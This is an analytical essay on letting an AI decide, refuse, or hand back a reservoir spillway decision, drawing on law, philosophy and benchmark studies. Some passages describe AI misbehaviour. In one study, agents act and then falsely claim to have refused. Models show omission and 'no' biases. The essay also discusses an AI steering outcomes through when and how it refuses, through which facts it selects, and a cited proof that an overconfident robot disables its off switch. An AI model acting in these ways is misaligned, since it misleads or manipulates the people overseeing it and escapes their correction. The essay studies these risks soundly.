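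Many people would prefer not to hand decisions over. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the die and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain which of three AI advisers they would use for various hypothetical tasks. When the adviser would only give advice, 12% chose none of them, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

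### The law in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

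In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an exemption that the word "solely" seems to create for decisions in which an employee acts on a number produced by a machine. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan after a bad score asked the agency about it, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have found nobody who met the tests of admitting to the choice or giving the reasons for it, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

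The court's approach fits the distinction between advice and handover at the reservoir, which depends on whether a person still makes a real choice after the AI answers. The farmers probably couldn't use Article 22, because it covers decisions based on data about particular people, and the spillway decision depends on data about rain and concrete.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant to them. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include safety components in the water supply, so a system that controls a reservoir might qualify. The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others,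 according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 ensures that somebody can override the AI, but it doesn't require that person to make the decision. The board could hand the choice to the AI, give the technician an override switch and comply, while leaving her in the moral crumple zone. Article 26 gives her some protection by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A technician who would need the board's permission to stop the gates lacks that authority.

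### The case for a gap

The law treats the absence of a responsible person as a defect. Danaher argues that it can be a benefit, because some choices are tragic. He calls a choice tragic when two moral obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and whoever decides must leave one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has wronged the patient who dies.

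Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which requires self-deception. They can take responsibility, which brings guilt and exposes them to punishment for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can delegate, which usually passes the distress to someone else. His example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. As far as anyone knows, a machine doesn't suffer from making the choice, so delegating to it relieves one person without burdening another. But this works only if people accept the gap. If they blame the board's members as though they had chosen the outcome, the members bear the burden again.

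Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the conflicting values. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Some critics say a lottery would spare people the choice just as well. He agrees when the considerations are finely balanced, but when they are numerous or uneven, he wants a machine that can weigh them. In the reservoir case, using such a machine means letting the AI's leaning decide, which gives it a full bit of influence. Danaher's main argument thus supports delegating the kind of decision that low-impact designers most want to keep away from an AI.

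The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce responsibility. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, he sees no reason why they should be less responsible for having a machine divide it. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who can't agree how to split a field fairly and go to an arbitrator. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be blameless whatever the arbitrator decides, and the purpose of arbitration is to separate the two decisions.

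The example works less well for the reservoir, because an arbitrator is a person who can explain her ruling and answer for misconduct. The two farmers also agreed to arbitration, whereas the people below the dam never agreed to let an AI decide. Danaher's answer suits a case in which everyone affected has accepted the machine beforehand better than it suits this one.

People may also call a choice tragic merely to avoid blame for it. Danaher recognises this risk and wants people to discuss openly, before they hand over a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of human control. He suggests that public insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm. A board with a few hours until midnight has little time for such a discussion, though it could have held one months earlier.

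The hardest objection for Danaher is that machines can make tragic choices more painful. To program a system that predicts reoffending, for instance, someone must decide how to trade off different kinds of fairness that no system can fully satisfy at once. The programmer may have to write down a trade-off that a judge could leave vague. Danaher replies that designers can also build systems that combine the considerations without showing how, and that this opacity may sometimes be better for tragic choices. Such a system would spare the board that pain, but it would deliberately fail the reasons test, and the farmers would never learn why they lost their crop.

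### What the affected people are due

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people subject to a grave decision have a claim on the person who makes it. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, the defendant deserves a decision from a human who understands what the sentence will do to the defendant's life and who takes on the decision as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and sees it as part of the respect people deserve as moral agents. An AI can't provide it, even if it would reach the same verdict as the judge.

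The objection therefore holds even when the AI decides correctly. If the AI opens the spillway and later evidence proves that this saved the town, nobody has a mistake to answer for, but on Susienka's view the board has still failed the farmers. Compensation would not fix the problem, because the farmers lacked someone who faced them as people when deciding to flood their land. She adds that people who keep handing over such decisions damage themselves, because they stop exercising their own judgement and lose the sense that their society is theirs to shape.

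Susienka and Danaher agree that these choices distress the people who make them. Danaher sees the distress mainly as a harm to the decision maker, and so as something worth reducing. But Susienka thinks some of it is a fitting response to what the decision does to another person, and she would worry about a decision maker who felt nothing.

Susienka's argument is strongest for judges and doctors, who deal with one identifiable person and already have duties to that person. She sets aside urgent cases such as weapons and self-driving cars, where humans may have no time to take back control. The reservoir case falls between these, because the board's office gives it duties to the farmers and the town, but it decides about hundreds of people at once and has only until midnight. Susienka also allows exceptions. She doesn't want to deny an AI judge to a defendant who might prefer one because courts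 have long treated his group unfairly. By the same reasoning, her objection to the handover would be weaker if the farmers distrusted the board and asked for the AI.

Susienka holds that a person who merely reports a machine's conclusion hasn't taken responsibility for it, so it would not be enough for the board to send a member to tell the farmers what the AI chose. The member would have to examine the case for flooding the fields, accept it and endorse the decision as her own before the gates opened. The board would then have made the decision itself, with the AI as its adviser.

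## Refusing to decide

Refusing here means declining to make a decision and not arranging for anyone else to make it. The AI may tell the board that it has declined. It doesn't ask for permission or more facts, and it doesn't press the members to vote, because those steps would return the decision to the board.

### What follows a refusal

The impact of declining depends on whether the board can still make the decision. If the AI declines at eight in the evening, while the members are still in the room, they may take up the decision again and vote as they would have without the AI. The spillway then opens with probability 0.7, as in the baseline, and the AI's impact is 0. If the members have gone home and nobody can reach them, the spillway stays closed and the impact is 0.7.

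Let r be the probability that the board takes the decision up again. The spillway then opens with probability 0.7r, so the impact is 0.7(1 − r), or 0.35 if r is 0.5. A board that reconvenes in a hurry might also vote differently. If haste makes it timid and it opens the spillway with probability 0.5, the refusal has an impact of 0.2, even though people made the choice.

The AI's influence is 0 bits in every one of these cases, but only if it refuses whichever way it leans.

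### Refusing only one of the answers

Suppose the board has gone home, and the AI opens the spillway if it prefers it open and refuses to decide if it prefers it closed. Because the spillway stays closed when the AI refuses, the outcome always matches its preference. The AI therefore has 1 bit of influence, as much as an AI that openly decides.

If the board is still there to vote after a refusal, the AI has less control:

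| The AI's rule | Influence if the board has gone home | Influence if the board votes after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Open the spillway if it leans that way, otherwise refuse | 1 bit | 0.17 bits |
| Keep it closed if it leans that way, otherwise refuse | 0 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Always decide | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The 0.17 is low because this board would probably have opened the spillway anyway. An AI that steps in only to keep the spillway closed has more influence over the same board, because it blocks the option the members usually choose. When the members are at home, that AI has no influence, since the spillway stays closed whether the AI decides or refuses.

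Even an AI that always refuses can steer the result by choosing when to refuse. If it favours opening the spillway, it can decline at eight, and the board will vote. If it favours keeping the spillway closed, it can wait until five to midnight, when nobody is left to vote. The spillway opens with probability 0.7 if the AI declines at eight and 0 if it waits, which gives the AI 0.49 bits of influence. It could also steer the result through its wording, for instance by adding that the dam looks sound.

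So whether the AI refuses, when it refuses, and how it words the refusal must not depend on its leaning or on anything that reveals its leaning.

The conditions for refusing should also exclude the AI's confidence, though this is less obvious. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations settle in advance when an AI should step back and leave people to decide unaided. Some of its conditions concern the task, as when a law firm allows ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients. Those conditions stay the same whatever the AI concludes about a particular case. The paper also suggests withholding the AI's output when it is too uncertain, which makes sense for an adviser. But suppose an AI that holds the decision is always sure when it favours opening the spillway and unsure when it favours leaving it closed. If it refuses whenever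 it is unsure, it will refuse only when it favours leaving the spillway closed, which is selective refusal.

*Designing for Doubt* offers a way around this. It proposes checks outside the model that block an action when a specific requirement, such as authorisation, is missing. The organisation's policy determines which actions count as high-impact. In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven model families, such checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised tasks. A reservoir board could similarly lock the gate controls unless the AI has an instruction that names the outcome. Whatever the AI's own judgment about the dam, it could then carry out a vote but could not act on "you decide".

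### Doing harm and letting it happen

Refusing appeals partly because many people believe that letting harm happen is less serious than causing it. On this view, an AI that opens a dam's spillway has flooded the fields, while one that refuses has only failed to prevent a disaster if the dam fails.

The philosopher Philippa Foot supported the distinction by comparing two rescues. In one, a driver hurries to save five people from drowning and has to leave one person to drown elsewhere. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people would allow the first rescue and forbid the second. Warren Quinn explained the difference in terms of what people are owed. If others could run a man over whenever doing so would save more people, his life would belong to them rather than to him. The person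 left to drown has a claim to help, which is weaker than a claim not to be killed. By this reasoning, the farmers have a claim not to have their land deliberately flooded, and that claim counts in addition to the value of the crop.

James Rachels argued the other side in 1975 by comparing two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in meaning to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered in itself, the second man would have behaved less badly, and hardly anyone thinks he did. Rachels concluded that killing usually seems worse because of other things that tend to go with it, such as a worse motive.

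Rachels's example shows that the distinction sometimes makes no difference, but it may still matter in other cases. The second man could have saved the boy without hurting anyone, whereas protecting the town from the reservoir means flooding the farmers' fields. Foot's rescues are therefore the better guide to the spillway decision, though lost crops are much less serious than a death.

The AI differs from the driver because the board has given it the decision. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse himself by saying he merely let it happen, since watching the water is his job. An AI that refuses at once resembles someone who turns down the lifeguard's job while other people are still on the beach. If it waits until nearly midnight, the board has relied on it for hours and has stopped looking after the dam, so the AI's delay is part of the reason nobody voted. The distinction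 therefore gives some support to an early refusal and very little to a late or silent one.

The distinction between causing a result and letting it happen excuses the people who build such an AI even less. They choose a policy for many reservoirs and can foresee that at some of them a refusal will leave the gates shut with nobody in charge. Which result counts as "letting it happen" also depends on how somebody designed the gates. If they opened automatically at midnight, the AI would flood the fields by refusing. The impact penalty R does not depend on the distinction.

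### How well present agents hold back

An AI can refuse every handover only if it notices each one and stops before acting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested a broader version of this ability in 17 language models working as agents with software tools. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. The agent should carry out one and hold back from the other, either by explicitly refusing or by asking for clarification.

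An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. One that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that acts at random can expect at most 25%. The reasons for holding back come in eight types:

| What is wrong | Types of scenario | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the means | Insufficient tools; a tool that fails | 61% |
| The consequences are out of proportion | A high-stakes action; a risk that emerges during the task | 46% |
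| Information is missing or doubtful | A missing detail; an ambiguous action; conflicting evidence | 40% |
| The instructions contradict each other | Conflicting constraints | 33% |

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the agents succeeded at 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back from 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. Opus 4.7 was the only agent that did better at holding back than at completing tasks. The agents were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They refused about 63% of the time when the task involved such an action and 62% of the time when it was only a request for information.

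Of the eight types, high-stakes actions are the closest to the reservoir case, and scores on them ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But none of the types is specifically about people handing a decision to an AI. Language models wrote all the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each agent tried each task only once. The paper dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

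In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead. In another 17.8%, it stopped without refusing or asking a question, so the user had no clear sign that the task needed attention. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. An AI would make the same mistake if it opened the spillway and then declined to decide.

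### The bias towards doing nothing

Agents with tools tend to act too readily, but models that answer moral questions often lean too far toward inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

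The first of the four studies gave 285 Americans and four models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required leaving things as they were.

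Cheung and colleagues found that the models had a separate bias towards answering "no", which people didn't share. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media. Such a model might answer "no" whether a board asked if it should open the spillway or if it should leave it closed.

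Both biases probably come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Dolan describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the raw model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. But this evidence comes from a single family of models.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by testing 13 models on 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model is asked whether to request the killing. In the other, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model is asked whether to stop it. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it seems to be choosing inaction for its own sake.

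Across the eight models in the main test, the share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Among five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17.9% and Grok 4.3 in 11.9%. In each of the three model families compared by size, the larger model did so less often. But some models erred toward intervention. Grok 4.3 chose to intervene in both versions of 14.7% of the dilemmas, more often than it chose inaction in both.

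These rates are higher than a random set of dilemmas would give, because Lee and colleagues kept the ones on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Choosing inaction also always meant answering "no", so their test can't separate omission bias from the bias towards "no". Small details of presentation also affect results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

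Prompts helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, double inaction fell from 30.0% to 14.0% on average, but double intervention rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking a model to argue against its first answer made the bias towards inaction worse.

A model with omission bias is deciding, not refusing, when it tells the board to leave the spillway closed. Its influence is still 1 bit, because the spillway would open if the model leaned the other way. The bias only makes the model's leaning easier to predict. The biased answer may also do more harm than a refusal would, since members who think they have received a judgement about the dam have no reason to come back and vote.

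An AI's refusal to decide can be weak. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, which occasionally declined to choose on the ground that an AI has no moral preferences. The study then sent a standard message asking the model to choose one of the options. A board in a hurry might also ask again, so an AI meant to refuse every decision it is handed has to keep refusing.

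### Who answers for a choice left unmade

If the board learns of the refusal in time and votes, its members pass the choice, reasons and consequences tests as they would have without the AI. If they learn of it in time and do nothing, they are still answerable, because they knew the decision was theirs again, they can explain why they didn't act, and the townspeople can demand their dismissal if the dam fails.

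The situation is worse if the AI stops without telling anyone, as the agents Liu and colleagues tested often did. Then nobody chose to keep the spillway closed, and the members can answer only for handing over the decision, because they believed the AI was dealing with it. People can blame them for going home without checking, or blame whoever supplied an AI that could stop silently. A message at five to midnight is hardly better, because the members would learn of the refusal too late to meet.

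An inquiry would therefore need to know when the AI declined and when the board found out. *Designing for Doubt* recommends recording, for each pause, what was missing, what the agent did about it and how the matter ended. For a refusal, the record should also include when a person received the message.

Even a complete record of one night won't expose selective refusal. If the AI declined to decide because it wanted the spillway closed, the log shows that the AI refused and the board was absent, just as it would if the AI refused all such decisions. The board members then take the blame for a result that the AI selected. Investigators could test for this by rerunning the case and altering the evidence about the dam until the AI's leaning changes. If the AI refuses in one version and decides in the other, its refusal depends on its leaning.

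## Handing the choice back

An AI that hands the choice back declines to make it, but also contacts the board's members, tells them that the decision is theirs again, and checks that somebody has received the message. The impact is again 0.7(1 − r), where r is the probability that the board takes the decision up, and the extra steps are meant to bring r close to 1. If nobody replies, what the AI should do depends on the other policies.

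### Three forms of return

In a *bare return*, the AI tells the board members only that they have to choose, and by when. In a *return with information*, it also gives them facts about the dam, the weather and the farmland. In a *return with a recommendation*, it also tells them which option it would pick.

If the AI hands the decision back without adding anything, it has no influence, as long as it would do so whichever option it preferred. If the board then votes as it would have without the AI, the AI has no impact either.

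An AI that hands a decision back with new information can have an impact without having any influence. Suppose the AI has read a sensor that the board hasn't seen and reports a new crack in the dam. The board then opens the spillway with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the impact is 0.2. But the influence is 0 bits if the AI would have reported the crack whichever option it favoured.

That changes once the AI selects its facts. Suppose it mentions the crack when it favours opening the spillway, and only that the crops are a week from harvest when it favours keeping it closed. If the board opens with probability 0.9 after hearing about the crack and 0.4 after hearing about the crops, the AI has 0.21 bits of influence, although everything it told the board was true. The board can prevent this by deciding in advance what the AI must report.

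If the AI makes a recommendation, its influence depends on how often the board follows it. Suppose the board does so half the time and otherwise votes as before. If the AI recommends opening the spillway, it opens with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the AI recommends keeping it closed, the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. These differ from the baseline of 0.7 by 0.15 and 0.35, so the average impact is 0.25. If a fair coin sets the AI's leaning, the spillway opens with probability 0.6 overall, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the leaning reduces this to 0.77 bits on average, so the influence is about 0.2 bits.

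| How often the board follows the AI | Chance of opening if the AI recommends it | Chance of opening if the AI recommends closed | Average impact | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.05 bits |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 bits |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.72 bits |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The average impact rises in proportion to how often the board follows the AI's recommendations, but the AI's influence starts low and climbs steeply. A board that ignores most recommendations is fairly safe from the AI's leaning, but one that follows nearly all of them has more or less handed the decision to the AI again.

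### Why an uncertain AI gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason why an AI might consult people even if nobody has ordered it to. In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her.

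Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the user never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

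Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, asking a faultless human is never worse than the best alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this result to a standard theorem that information never has negative expected value to a decision-maker.

People make mistakes, so let e be the share of cases in which she makes the wrong call, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is now worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 that is 2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by asking. The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted at once. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should ask exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good would therefore not consult anyone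 who is wrong more than 5% of the time.

The paper uses a gentler model of error, in which the human goes wrong mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² (this μ is not the weight on the impact penalty), then

gain from asking = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how sharply the human's readiness to allow the action rises with its true worth, and E[π′] is the average of π′. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The robot gains by asking when it is uncertain enough, and her answers follow the action's worth closely enough, to outweigh that loss. The paper's example of when not to ask is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it is supposed to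 do, and the toddler couldn't judge a problem with the driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers could try to make the robot ask more often by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to ask but less valuable to the human, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines the opposite mistake, and proves that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

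This argument fails for a low-impact AI because the AI has less reason to ask as it grows more confident. Suppose the AI is sure on half of all nights, regardless of which way it leans, and it decides on those nights and returns the choice on the others. The spillway then opens with probability 0.85 if the AI leans towards opening and 0.35 if it doesn't. These probabilities, and the resulting influence of 0.2 bits, are the same as with a board that follows half of the AI's recommendations. A low-impact AI has to return the decision even on the nights when it is sure. A penalty that includes the board's vote in the baseline gives it a reason to do so, because returning the choice keeps R near zero however confident the AI is.

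There may also be decisions where an AI can't be confident which option is better. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human to make them. She defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and they aren't equally good. One of her examples is choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. The off-switch game can't represent such a choice, because it treats the action's worth as a single number, which must be above, below or equal to the worth of stopping. If choosing between flooding the farmland and risking the town is hard in this sense, an AI could know every fact about the dam and still have no grounds for confidence in either option. The choice is probably hard only on some nights, since opening the spillway is plainly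 better if the dam is very likely to fail.

### Asking a mentor before irreversible steps

The off-switch game has one round. Other researchers have studied agents that face a long series of decisions, some of them irreversible, and can ask a human mentor at any step.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Most learning theory only requires the average harm from mistakes to shrink over time, which is not enough when a single mistake can destroy a dam.

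Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a smaller and smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. To prove it, they divide the possible situations into many small regions, so that the mentor's answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks has no answer for most regions and has to guess.

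The agent can succeed if two assumptions hold. The first is that an action that was safe when the mentor took it is nearly as safe in a similar situation. The second is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn. The agent then follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy, but occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random. It also asks whenever the situation is unlike any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the series gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

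The share of decisions on which the agent asks for help may shrink very slowly. If n quantities describe each situation, the upper bound on the number of questions in T decisions grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Without its other factors, the bound allows 100,000 questions in a million decisions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. The agent may need fewer, but for something as complicated as a reservoir, the guarantee allows it to ask nearly every time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, and the share of decisions on which they ask also shrinks to zero.

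*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor without assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. The agent keeps a large set of possible models of the world and ranks them by how well they fit its experience. It takes the top-ranked models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It defers when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than this cautious plan, or when even the cautious plan could end with no reward.

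In the long run this agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The safety guarantee is that, as the percentage approaches 100, it becomes almost certain that the agent will never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it what to avoid. The proof requires that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that the event can be detected using these models. The agent would also need an impractical amount of computing power except in very simple settings, and the results don't give a time by which it will match the mentor.

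Both guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if people can't find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task.

Both also count it as a success when the agent asks fewer questions over time, since an agent that can manage alone is more useful. A low-impact AI shouldn't learn to make the board's decisions without asking. Cohen and Hutter give an example of what can happen when it does. A mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. However cautious the agent is, it ends up picking heads more than half the time. This breaks no precedent, because the mentor sometimes picks heads too. At the reservoir, the board opens the spillway on some nights and leaves it closed on others, so there is precedent for both, and such an agent could drift towards the option its reward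 favours.

### How often current models hand a choice back

Sturgeon and colleagues found a mean of 39.2% for leaving important life decisions with the user, but scores varied widely. Anthropic scored highest and xAI lowest, with Google at 42.5%, Meta at 30.3% and OpenAI at 26.1% in between. OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 and 2.1% for its smaller version, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will score.

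In early trials, the models consistently left the decision with the user. The researchers then added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress, and these were apparently enough to change the answer in most cases. A board with a few hours left before a midnight deadline has a better reason to hand over the decision than most of those simulated users had.

OpenAI's o3 graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same replies, and its grades for this behaviour closely matched o3's, with an agreement of 0.927, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also asked 468 people to grade a sample of replies from all six parts of the benchmark. The people's average grades agreed only moderately with o3's, at 0.583, but the people agreed even less with one another. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and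 later ones may behave differently.

The typical reply is a reluctant recommendation to a user who has promised to follow it. It belongs in the last row of the table above, because its influence is a full bit.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that can act for themselves. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

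In one comparison, the models first judged the proposed action in 48 of the scenarios, and then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question to the user. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The tools always included a way to ask the user a question. The experiment can't identify the cause of the drop, because the two settings also differed in other ways. For instance, the models had to work out the action themselves in the tasks, and nothing mentioned permission. Still, a board that asks an AI whether it would return a spillway decision will learn little about what the AI does when it operates the spillway.

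Most of the scenarios come in pairs that vary one feature, which shows what makes a model hold back. Whether the user had asked for the action mattered by far the most. When the instruction covered only something narrower, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. These figures rest on 12 pairs per feature, and more than half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Still, they are a bad sign for handovers, because a board that tells the AI to choose has plainly asked it to act, which removes the cue that restrained the models most.

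An AI can ask people a question without handing the choice back to them. If it asks whether it may open the spillway, it has already picked an option, so the request works as a recommendation. If it asks for the latest rainfall figure and then decides for itself, it keeps its full bit of influence.

In the most encouraging result, Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly in at least 97% of cases. All their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were artificial, but a board would probably do better to write down that the AI must return every spillway decision than to rely on the AI's judgment about when to ask.

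### Approval without scrutiny

A board that approves whatever the AI proposes has a follow rate of 100%, which gives the AI a full bit of influence. In the off-switch example, such a board is wrong whenever the action is bad, which is 40% of the time. Asking it is worth 2, the same as not asking.

Approving a plan can also be harder than making one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions alone. A board that would never choose to empty the reservoir in one night might still approve a long schedule of gate movements that does so.

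When a person gives a careless "yes", a model may do more than the person intended. When a model in Pochampally's tasks stopped to ask a question, it got a fixed reply to go ahead. After simple requests for permission, the models acted 97.5% of the time, as they should have. But "yes" doesn't answer a question that offers the user an alternative, and the models still took the action originally proposed after 65% of those questions. They also did so after 75% of the questions that mixed a request for permission with a request for information.

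The AI can make careless approval harder by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes". It could require the board to reply "open" or "closed" with a sentence of reasons, and withhold any recommendation until the members have taken a first vote. A member determined to defer to the AI will still ask which option it prefers, but the board's rules could forbid it to answer.

### Deadlines and repeated handovers

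People probably accept a recommendation more readily when they have less time to discuss it. Suppose the board would follow half of the AI's recommendations at eight in the evening and 90% of them at half past eleven. With these invented rates, waiting would raise the AI's influence from 0.2 to 0.72 bits even if its recommendations stayed the same. The AI should therefore hand the decision back as soon as it receives it, without facts or a recommendation, and before it has worked out which option it favours, so that its preference can't affect the timing. It can send facts as they come in. If the board wants a recommendation, the AI should give it while the members still have time to reject it.

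People also make more mistakes when they are rushed. In the off-switch example, asking gains 3 if the human is wrong 10% of the time and loses 0.5 if she is wrong 45% of the time. An AI that asked only when it expected to gain by asking would take over just when the board was under the most pressure, and it could create that pressure itself by asking late.

When the AI hands the choice back, the board may also answer "no, you decide". Suppose the board does this with probability 0.8 each time, and the AI hands the choice back three times before giving in. The AI then decides with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, which gives it 0.21 bits of influence. Once boards learn that the AI gives in after the third time, they can insist every time, and its influence rises to 1 bit. An AI that never gives in keeps its influence at 0. If the board never gives in either, the spillway stays closed and the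 impact is 0.7, the same as after an ignored refusal.

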